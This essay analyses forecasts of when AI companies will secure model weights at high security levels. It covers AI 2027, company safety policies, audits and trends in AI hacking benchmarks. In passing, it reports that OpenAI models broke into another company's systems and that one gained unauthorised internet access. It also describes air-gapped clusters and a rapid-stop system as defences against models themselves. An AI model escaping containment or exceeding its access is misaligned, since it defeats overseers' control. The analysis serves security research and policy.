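The chance is constant when k = 1 and rises steeply when k = 3. Setting the expression to 0.5 gives a median of 3.88 years for k = 1 and 3.27 years for k = 3.

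| | Constant chance (k = 1) | Rising chance (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 arrives in 2025 | 16% | 2% |
| SL5 arrives in 2026, if it hasn't already | 16% | 13% |
| SL5 arrives in 2027, if it hasn't already | 16% | 31% |
| SL5 arrives before 2028 | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Median date | November 2028 | April 2028 |
| Date by which the chance reaches 80% | Early 2034 | April 2029 |

The medians are only about seven months apart, but the dates in the last row differ by almost five years. A single probability for one deadline therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the median, at least when the probability is close to 50 per cent, but very little information about how late SL5 might be. Estimating the worst plausible delay requires a second probability, such as one for 2032, which the poll didn't include.

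Neither pattern is fully convincing. A 16 per cent chance in 2025 is hard to believe, given that RAND had judged SL5 out of everyone's reach the year before. The rising pattern implies a 92 per cent chance by the end of 2029, which leaves at most 8 per cent for the chance that no company ever decides to pay for SL5. A participant who thought that outcome more likely than not would have no median date, even if they gave 41.5 per cent for 2028.

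The choice also affects what the old figure implies today. If no such cluster has reached SL5 by October 2026, and we ignore all other news, the chance that one does so before 2028 is about 20 per cent under the constant pattern and 35 per cent under the rising one. Both are below 41.5 per cent because part of the forecast period has passed.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

A scenario can't be more probable than any one of the events in it, because every case in which the whole scenario happens is also a case in which that event happens. Judging a scenario to be more probable than one of its events is called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), and one of their experiments was about scenario forecasts.

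In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it.

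The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested the role of causes by asking about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. They explain this by saying that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the two together.

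One objection is that people may misread the question, for example by taking "and" to mean something else. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a real bet of $25 on the rolls of a die, and worded the central choice without "and" or "probability". One sequence was the same as another but with an extra roll in front, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Still, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence. But the researchers designed their questions to provoke the error, so we can't infer from these rates how often people who read scenarios make it.

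The theft in AI 2027 plays the same part as the invasion of Poland. It is hard to see why a company would accept the cost and inconvenience of SL5 unprompted, but the effort makes sense if China has just stolen its best model. "Theft, then SL5 by December 2027" may therefore feel more likely than "SL5 by December 2027", though it can't be more likely. *Burdensome Details*, an essay that applies this research to futurists, recommends asking where each specific detail came from, including why the country in the story is China. Replacing "China" with "a state" can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

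Another remedy is to count cases instead of judging percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a version of the heart attack question in percentages of the men surveyed, 65 per cent of the students made the error. Only 25 per cent made it when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11 per cent when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

### A chain of two poll answers

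Counting cases works for the January poll too. Imagine 1,000 futures in which a state steals the weights of a leading US model in 2027. With the poll's average of 46.9 per cent, the US government finds out within a month in 469 of them. If the average of 32.8 per cent for a successful urgent intervention applies once that has happened, the government raises security to SL5 within six months in 154 of the 469. The chance of the whole chain, given a theft, is therefore:

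0.469 × 0.328 ≈ 0.15

The middle assumption is necessary because the two questions cover different cases. The detection question covered any state and any frontier model. The intervention question covered only China and an AI that solves every task in Cybench, and it had no condition on how quickly the government found out. The theft of a less capable model might provoke a weaker response.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the same people answered both questions. Suppose five participants trusted the government and said 76.9 and 55.6 per cent, while the other five said 16.9 and 10. The averages would match the poll's, but multiplying each participant's two answers and then averaging the results would give 22 per cent for the chain. If the participants who were confident about detection doubted intervention instead, the result would be 9 per cent. Without the individual answers,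 15 per cent is best read as about 10 to 20.

This is not the probability of SL5, because a government might find out after three months and still act, or step in without any theft. The participants must have had such routes in mind, since even if a theft were certain, a chain with a 15 per cent chance could account for at most 15 of the 41.5 percentage points they gave to SL5 before 2028. Most of the probability in the poll therefore comes from other routes, although the theft matters a great deal to the arrival of WSL5 in the story.

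### The case for detail, and its cost

AI 2027 defends telling a detailed story instead of publishing only probabilities, even though detail easily misleads. Its foreword compares the work to the US military's war games about Taiwan and argues that describing the whole picture reveals questions and connections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A detailed scenario also lets others check years later who was right.

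Lifland gave AXRP an example. The team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months, but they couldn't find political conditions that seemed realistic to them. A bare probability of success would have hidden this difficulty. Similarly, the story specifies how fast the stolen files leave the data centre, so readers of the security supplement can notice that this speed is hard to reconcile with the security level in the table.

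Tversky and Kahneman accept part of this defence, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. They also defend specific forecasts in general. For example, a prediction that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent may be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although it is more likely to be wrong. But they object to using a scenario as the main tool for estimating probabilities. It is easy to picture a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, but the plan can also fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

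Detail in a scenario can mislead readers, who may take it as a sign of confidence. AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that AI 2027's authors were confident of a milestone in 2027, although the scenario stresses its uncertainty several times. A note added to the foreword in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' mode, the single year they considered most likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critical post on LessWrong, had already pointed out that almost nobody associated with the scenario seemed to expect events to go as fast as it depicts.

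Lifland conceded that the title had probably contributed to the fixation on one year, which was stronger than the team had expected. He still thought that many readers had moved in the right direction, towards taking fast progress seriously. That may be true of people who had never considered the possibility, but someone deciding when to start building a secure data centre needs to know how likely the date is. The team now publishes full probability distributions for its AI milestones, and doing the same for the security dates would make them much more useful.

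### Turning a scenario date into a range

A reader can get a rough probability range from a scenario date even without a published distribution. The steps below use Dean's date for WSL5 as an example.

1. **State the event without the story.** Here it is "the leading US company is at WSL5 by the end of 2027". The theft, the spies and the president's decisions are left out, because SL5 counts whichever way it comes about.

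2. **Find out what the date represents.** The scenario follows the authors' most likely year for AI progress, which was earlier than their medians. The date for WSL5 depends on that pace, so 50 per cent is too high a starting point unless there is separate evidence for it.

3. **Look for a probability from outside the story, and bring it up to date.** The poll's 41.5 per cent is the closest, although it was for a cluster and used RAND's SL5. After allowing for the time that has passed, it becomes 20 to 35 per cent.

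4. **Split the future by the story's main condition.** Take a 20 per cent chance that AI progresses about as fast as in the scenario. Suppose that the chance of WSL5 by the deadline is 40 to 70 per cent in that case and 2 to 10 per cent otherwise. (These two ranges are invented, and readers should use their own.) The low end is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 10 per cent. The high end is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22 per cent.

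5. **Keep the full width of the answers.** Together, the two methods give 10 to 35 per cent. Averaging them would hide how much depends on the assumptions.

6. **Adjust for news that the forecasters didn't have.** The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 at the earliest, for example, is a reason to stay near the bottom of the range.

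## What company policies and outside audits show about security

Some news that should change a forecast comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety policy that says how the company will protect a model if it gains certain dangerous capabilities. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls these policies a kind of roadmap because they set out which protections a company needs by the time each capability arrives. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and advises companies on these policies. In the original idea, a company without the required protections halts development until it has them.

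A forecaster can treat such a commitment as a conditional forecast by the organisation with the most control over the outcome. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a company's models reach the stated capability by the end of 2028. If they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that the company keeps its commitment, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it gets the protection to work by the deadline. The commitment then supports a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, that the protection is in place by then. Most of what follows is about the second figure, the chance that a company keeps its commitment.

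### Which capability triggers which protection

The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| Company | Capability | Security that follows | Attackers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keeps its present "ASL-3" protections or better | Most attackers, but not states that target the company |
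| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; recommends roughly SL4 to the industry | Well-resourced groups |
| Anthropic | Fully automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Research projects on stronger security, and logs of all critical AI development; recommends roughly SL4 to the industry | Top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive |
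| Google DeepMind | Makes severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation more likely | Recommends "level 2+" | Insiders and well-resourced groups other than states |
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Recommends level 3 | As for RAND's SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Recommends level 4, for the whole field | As for RAND's SL4 |
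| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "High" security standard | Internal and external adversaries, with no class given |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in any of these | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a "Critical" standard | Malicious insiders and outsiders, and the model itself |

None of the three companies plans for SL5, and Anthropic doesn't promise SL4 either. Its policy separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. For models that automate research, Anthropic itself plans to run "moonshot" research projects on security and to have AI search its development logs for threats, including threats from its own staff. It had launched the projects by April 2026, according to its web page that tracks changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).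 A forecaster can't tell from this which security level the projects will lead to.

Anthropic's recommendation also seems inconsistent. Anthropic wants a developer to show that stolen weights would not help even attackers backed by top-tier states, and expects this to require security roughly at SL4. But a model that can automate AI research is an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations, which SL4 isn't meant to stop. SL4 might still be enough if the leading states joined a credible safety regime, because Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attackers outside one. Otherwise, Anthropic's reasoning would imply a need for SL5.

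Google DeepMind gives reasons for not recommending higher security levels. It thinks the people who would gain most from a stolen model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft. It accepts that states may want a model that is good at hacking, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. Higher levels would therefore probably not justify the harm to innovation. For models that accelerate AI research, it expects much of the acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, which makes the weights alone less valuable. If so, the workflows are also worth stealing, but the recommended levels are for protecting weights.

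Google DeepMind created its own level 2+ by adding measures to RAND's SL2, such as background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and tests by specialists who imitate well-resourced attackers. Insiders and well-resourced attackers are largely the ones SL3 is meant to stop, but Google DeepMind doesn't claim that level 2+ stops them. The company also follows RAND's goals and principles for each level, not the specific measures in RAND's benchmarks. Anyone writing a forecast question about "RAND SL3" therefore needs to decide in advance whether a company's own "level 3" counts.

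OpenAI's High standard lists good practices, including layered defences, strict limits on access, approval by several people for critical changes, and independent audits. A company could follow all of these well enough to stop a criminal gang, or only well enough to stop an amateur.

The triggers for the strongest protections come late. Under Anthropic's policy, AI counts as having automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that total progress has to speed up, so the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools do much of the research but other sources of progress slow down by the same amount. At OpenAI, one sign of Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024,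 for several months in a row. Google DeepMind sets earlier alert thresholds, and OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a line. These measures may give the companies months of warning, but secure buildings and chips take years to build.

### Who decides whether the protection is good enough

Most of the checking happens inside the companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or their delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Google DeepMind leaves the judgement to "the appropriate governance function" and tests Google's infrastructure with simulated break-ins.

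Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic must show the report to an outside reviewer only in certain cases, such as when it covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also ask for an outside review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked, so it could pass every year even if a state could steal its model weights.

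### How Anthropic's standards have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and some of the changes affect what it protects against. In October 2024, for example, it dropped its ASL-2 commitment to protect against distillation. ASL-2 was its standard at the time, and Anthropic explained that models under it were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

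The most disputed change came on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic announced that its protections under the next standard, ASL-3, were in place. ASL-3 was meant to make the company highly protected against most attackers. From the start, it excluded attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and by about ten other groups with similar resources. The only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

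Stein-Perlman, in AI Lab Watch, suspects that Anthropic changed the standard because the company had to meet it and couldn't. He points out that the exclusion covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, probably including many employees. The exclusion may also extend to outside attackers, because those who can't break into the company directly can often hack an employee.

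Anthropic explains the change by the danger that ASL-3 was meant to address. If a model can help amateurs make weapons, Anthropic worries that large numbers of people will use it without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards on the public service than through theft of the weights, so the few employees who could steal them add little to the risk. The argument is reasonable for amateurs, but Anthropic could have made it when it first wrote the standard. The timing makes Stein-Perlman's suspicion plausible but doesn't prove it.

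Whatever the motive, the change shows that a forecast can come true even if the standard it names has been narrowed. Someone who predicted in 2024 that Anthropic would adopt ASL-3 in 2025 was right. But RAND's SL3 requires companies to deal with insiders, so meeting ASL-3 is not enough to reach SL3.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) moved protection of model weights against states from the company's own future obligations to its advice for the industry. In the previous version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and a later standard, ASL-4, was going to protect the weights against states. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in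 time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This should have lowered a forecaster's estimate of the chance that Anthropic reaches SL4 by itself, but perhaps not by much. The old promise had no specified controls and no date, and Stein-Perlman had already called it hardly better than "trust us". The new policy is at least clearer about what Anthropic's security depends on. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it promises to match them. Otherwise it can delay but doesn't have to.

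In a smaller change from July 2026, Anthropic stopped committing to show the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees access only for a group of at least 200 people, because the company is growing and some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely. RAND recommends this kind of compartmentalisation for research insights, although Anthropic's policy sets no security level for them.

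### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed

Some revisions strengthen a policy. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025. They ranged from about SL2 to about SL4 in the version Stein-Perlman reviewed. The 2026 version raised the lowest level to 2+ (Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), so models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks now need better protection against insiders.

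In 2025, OpenAI had no model with Critical capabilities and expected to update its framework again before it did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

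Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate security controls. It did halt part of the work. It paused all activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter requirements, which included better encryption and protection of the weights. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August, it wrote that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and that a significant number of workloads remained paused. In neither post did it call these requirements the missing Critical standard. So it isn't clear whether OpenAI followed its rule or replaced it with a milder one that allowed some development to continue. (In September it confirmed, in a post called Path to Astra, that the model had reached the Critical level.)

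OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, describes treating models as over a threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule out that they were. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "reached".

OpenAI reported that the new requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it, and it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. These measures are better evidence of a change in security than a promise would be, because a company has little reason to accept the delay and expense for show. However, OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems, so we can't tell how much it would have done because of the framework alone.

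According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company now trains frontier models in clusters that it has cut off from the internet entirely. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI has also built a system that can, within 35 seconds, stop a research workload from producing further output.

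The SL5 draft standard requires a training cluster without an internet connection, and OpenAI had one about four months after the July incident. OpenAI accepted this inconvenience before a law required it, which is evidence against the view that no company would. The draft standard also requires internal use to stay on the isolated network, but at OpenAI, once a model has passed to internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code.

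These measures also defend mainly against the models. They help against thieves who need the same route out as a model would, since a network that stops a model from getting out also makes it harder for a hacker to copy the weights out. They do much less against an engineer who has legitimate access to the weights and takes a bribe.

### Plans that may not survive

Stein-Perlman argues more broadly that, based on the published plans, we should expect weak security for powerful AI. He was writing about the 2025 policies, but most of his points still apply. The plans stop at SL3 or SL4. He argues that if a rival can immediately steal AI that greatly speeds up research, the developer can't spend much time on safety without falling behind. He also finds the plans too vague to hold anyone to. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he says it is impossible to evaluate a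 security level from principles like OpenAI's, though his impression is that the High standard sounds like SL2 or slightly better. He expects companies to abandon the plans when they become burdensome, and notes that each policy allows for this.

The current escape clauses differ in how much they require of the company. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. If every company judged its security by that comparison, all of them could stay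 at SL2 without breaking their own rules.

Asked in February 2025 how likely it was that one company's defection would lead others to defect, Painter declined to give a number but thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because another developer had. He still saw some value in companies stating this openly in their policies, because a company that writes down what responsible development requires, and then admits that it can't do this alone, gives governments something to enforce. Most of all, he wanted companies not to pretend that they had managed the risk.

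Stein-Perlman asked companies to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors. He expected the answer to be SL5 by the time AI made their staff ten times faster. Since February 2026, Anthropic has done roughly what he asked, but its answer is SL4, even for AI that can replace its entire research staff. Competition may therefore explain less of the gap between companies' security and SL5 than he thought, and companies may consider SL5 unnecessary or unachievable. Painter mentions a debate about whether anyone can keep a determined state out, or for how long.

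Strong security also takes resources, which is a problem especially for small companies. Some frontier developers have fewer than 30 employees, according to Painter, and one person told him that strong security might require the whole team to stop all other work. For a company like this, security tools that take fewer resources would help more than a stricter policy.

The trigger can fail as well as the response. Companies have usually argued that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous task, and Painter warned that tests hard enough to show this were becoming difficult to build. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its research thresholds, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. When tests no longer give a clear answer, the trigger works only if the company treats the threshold as crossed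 despite the burdensome obligation that follows, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Still, the policies probably do raise security. In Painter's experience, they lead companies to hire and spend more on security, because managers see that missing protections could delay a new model. So a forecaster might expect a company with such a policy to have better security than a similar company without one, even if neither reaches the stated level on time.

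### Why outsiders can't read off a level

Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. In October 2024 Anthropic published an overview of 17 kinds of security control that it planned for ASL-3, and said it had kept the description general to avoid helping attackers. One control was to plant fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone touches them. Anthropic could disclose that it planned to use these decoys, but publishing their locations would make them useless.

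An outsider who reads a company's list of security measures learns which measures it has but very little about how well they work. A rule that two people must approve access to the model weights could mean a careful review or a colleague who approves every request. The company could instead publish its security level without the details, but outsiders would have to trust it, and it has an interest in reporting a high level. Even an honest company could be wrong, because its records don't show flaws it hasn't discovered.

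This makes the competitor clauses hard to use. Anthropic will match its competitors if it has strong evidence that they can all contain the risk, but a competitor can't easily demonstrate strong security. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Better verification could trigger these commitments, even if it revealed nothing about defences.

Independent auditors can see information that the public can't. OpenAI already uses outside auditors for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, which examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Customers of ordinary software companies rely on the same audits. They are useful evidence against basic negligence, but neither tests whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

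How much an audit should move a forecast depends mostly on how often a company that falls short would pass. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is at SL4, and an auditor would pass 95 per cent of companies that really are. If the auditor also passed 30 per cent of those that aren't, a pass would raise our estimate to:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 44 per cent

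If the auditor wrongly passed only 5 per cent, the estimate would rise to 83 per cent. An audit of paperwork is probably closer to the first case. To get near the second, the auditor would need to attack the company's systems, staff and buildings with roughly the skill of a state.

### What new information is coming

The law already requires some disclosure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has to reassess the document at least once a year and will publish material changes within 30 days. OpenAI says in the framework that it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, and restricts outgoing traffic by default. It doesn't specify a RAND level or a class of attacker. Annual updates to such documents will show whether a company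 has added or dropped a type of control, which is a modest clue about whether its security is improving.

In August 2026 the EU requested information about security practices. Regulators can ask for details that no company would publish, so the answers may stay confidential. Forecasters may then have to infer their content from what the regulator does next. An order to improve security would be strong evidence of a weakness, but a lack of public action would reveal little.

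Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. Evaluators who work in the building could provide information sooner and notice things that a yearly audit misses, such as a rule that everyone ignores, but a foreign agency could also recruit them. Their usefulness for security forecasts will depend on whether they may examine defences against theft as well as how models behave, and on what they may publish.

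Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Still, an auditor who applied the same test to all six companies would give forecasters their first real basis for comparison. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since gone further, urging governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control and to support independent assessments. A company that wants its competitors bound by the same rules has a commercial reason to propose this, and the proposal fits the argument that no company can afford strong security alone.

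These checks can settle a forecast only if the auditor publishes a short verdict stating the asset, the class of attacker, the date and whether the audit included simulated attacks. Publishing these details would be of little help to a thief. Audits under Illinois law start in 2028, too late for a forecast about the end of 2027, such as Dean's date for WSL5, unless the auditors also examine what a company had in place the year before.

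## How fast attackers' AI tools improve, and what that does to a security level

A company that passes every audit and changes nothing can still be at a lower security level a year later, because RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do with a given budget. If AI lets a lone hacker with $10,000 do what once took a team with $1 million, defences that used to stop the lone hacker no longer do.

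Suppose thieves have two ways to get the model weights of an invented company, Larkfield. They can break in through its software, which takes $2 million worth of hackers' time. Or they can bribe an engineer with $1.2 million and pay hackers $300,000 to get the weights out unnoticed. AI makes the hackers' time cheaper but not the bribe.

| | Cost through the software | Cost through the engineer | Larkfield's level |
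|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | 3 |
| AI makes hacking 10 times cheaper | $200,000 | $1,230,000 | 2 |
| AI makes hacking 250 times cheaper | $8,000 | $1,201,200 | 1 |

At first, both routes cost more than the $1 million of an OC3 attacker, so Larkfield is at level 3. In the last row, someone with an OC2 budget of $10,000 can afford the theft, and Larkfield has dropped to level 1 with the same defences as before. If it then closed the software route completely, it would be back at level 3, because the bribe is still expensive. (The example ignores employees who steal for their own reasons, and treats anyone who can pay as certain to succeed.)

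A forecaster could avoid this problem by always judging Larkfield against the hackers of 2024. Larkfield would then stay at level 3, but that level would no longer show who can steal its weights today.

### What AI 2027 predicted

Dean forecast two measures of AI hacking ability. The first is performance on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The second is the hacking horizon, defined as in the January poll as the time a team of five would need for a task that an AI completes half the time.

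| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best US AI, Cybench | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Best US AI, hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Best Chinese AI, Cybench | 35% | 50% | 90% |
| Best Chinese AI, hacking horizon | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 hours |

The Cybench figures are for the best model inside a company, whether or not the public can use it. The AI may submit ten answers per problem, with feedback after each on whether it was right, but it must not cost more than a person doing the same work. Dean extrapolated from past scores using a logistic curve, which rises steeply in the middle and flattens near 100 per cent.

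He derived the horizons from first-solve times. A problem's first-solve time is how long the fastest team in the original contest needed, and on Cybench it ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. An AI that solves everything can therefore do contest problems that take a top team 25 hours. Because contest problems have clearer goals than real hacking, Dean treats solving nearly all of them as equivalent to succeeding at half of all hacking tasks of a given length. Contestants also know that a solution exists. In real hacking, he assumes, a team would have to try about five approaches before one worked, so he divides by five:

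25 hours ÷ 5 = 5 hours

That last step is open to question, because human experts would also lose time on approaches that fail, and the horizon measures tasks by how long humans take. If the correction applies equally to people and AI, the horizon shouldn't be divided and stays at 25 hours. If a team typically needs ten approaches instead of five, the horizon is 2.5 hours.

Cybench can't measure anything beyond its hardest problem, so for 2027 Dean ties the horizon to the speed of AI research. In this forecast, the horizon grows from 24 hours in April to 200,000 hours in December, about a century of full-time work for the team of five. The December figure depends on AI research speeding up a thousandfold, so readers who doubt that speedup have reason to doubt the figure too.

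### Cybench filled up early

Developers report hacking scores in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safety measures. According to *Section 3*, online notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 per cent of Cybench. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a month before the date for which Dean had forecast 80 per cent.

Dean's forecast of 80 per cent was about right or slightly too low, though the score isn't directly comparable with it. Anthropic gave the model one attempt at a time instead of ten, which makes the result more impressive, but left out five of the 40 problems for technical reasons. If Opus 4.5 had failed all five, its score would have been about 78 per cent. Cost is unlikely to change this conclusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute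 (AISI), found that a later model, Opus 4.6, needed only about $15 per task on a different set of hacking tasks that it solved reliably.

The notes list Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 100 per cent on Cybench, so the December 2026 forecast came true about ten months early. AI World describes that score as the result over 30 tries, but agrees that Mythos Preview solved everything at the first attempt in April. By then Anthropic no longer considered Cybench a useful measure of progress.

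Someone who used a different leaderboard might have judged the 2025 forecast wrong. TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 55 per cent. Opus 4.5 was a newer and larger model, which may explain part of the gap, but scores also depend on the number of attempts and the tools a tester provides, so a forecast question about Cybench should specify both.

### From eight months to less than five

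AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes of expert work in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It puts the doubling time at roughly eight months at most.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a faster estimate from February 2026. It found that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step before answering. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Dean's horizon for the best US AI grows sixfold between December 2025 and December 2026, almost exactly matching the faster rate. His horizon for the best Chinese AI grows tenfold.

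In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI has six tasks that take an expert eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. AISI therefore couldn't tell how long a task would have to be for the models to fail, or whether progress had permanently sped up.

The choice of trend could shift Larkfield's forecast by years. Suppose that the price of hackers' work halves whenever the task length doubles, which AISI doesn't claim. The cost of the software route would then fall from $2 million to $1 million, dropping Larkfield to level 2, after eight months on the slower trend or 4.7 months on the faster one. It would reach $10,000 after between seven and eight halvings, or about five years on the slower trend and three on the faster one.

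### Hours that don't measure the same thing

The published measurement closest to Dean's horizon comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed half the tasks that take human experts about three hours. Lyptus found that the task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

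| Measure | Human time | Success rate | Tasks | Limit on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's hacking horizon | Team of five top professionals | 50% | All hacking | No more time or money than the team |
| Lyptus Research's horizon | Professional experts | 50% | Offensive security | 2 million tokens |
| AISI's horizon since 2026 | A cyber expert, timed for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest | 80% | Short, self-contained | 2.5 million tokens |
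| Cybench score | None | Share of problems solved | Contest problems | Set by each tester |

The same result can give very different horizons. On AISI's longest task, Mythos Preview completed work that would take an expert 12 hours. Five experts dividing that work perfectly would need 2.4 hours. If we also apply Dean's division by five, because AISI's tasks resemble contest problems, the horizon falls to 29 minutes. These figures are minimums, since the model never failed the task.

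We can still roughly check the five-hour forecast. If Lyptus's three-hour figure from February 2026 kept doubling every 5.7 months, it would reach about ten hours in December for one expert, or two hours for a team of five. Dean's five hours is between the two, so the forecast looks reasonable, but nobody has published a measurement that settles it. The April models also did better than the trend, which suggests that five hours may be too low.

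Dean's predicted gap between US and Chinese AI has held up well. In his table, the best Chinese AI reaches a two-hour horizon in December 2026, about six months after the best US one. AISI tested two Chinese models with freely available weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and mostly found them four to seven months behind the best closed models. In 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

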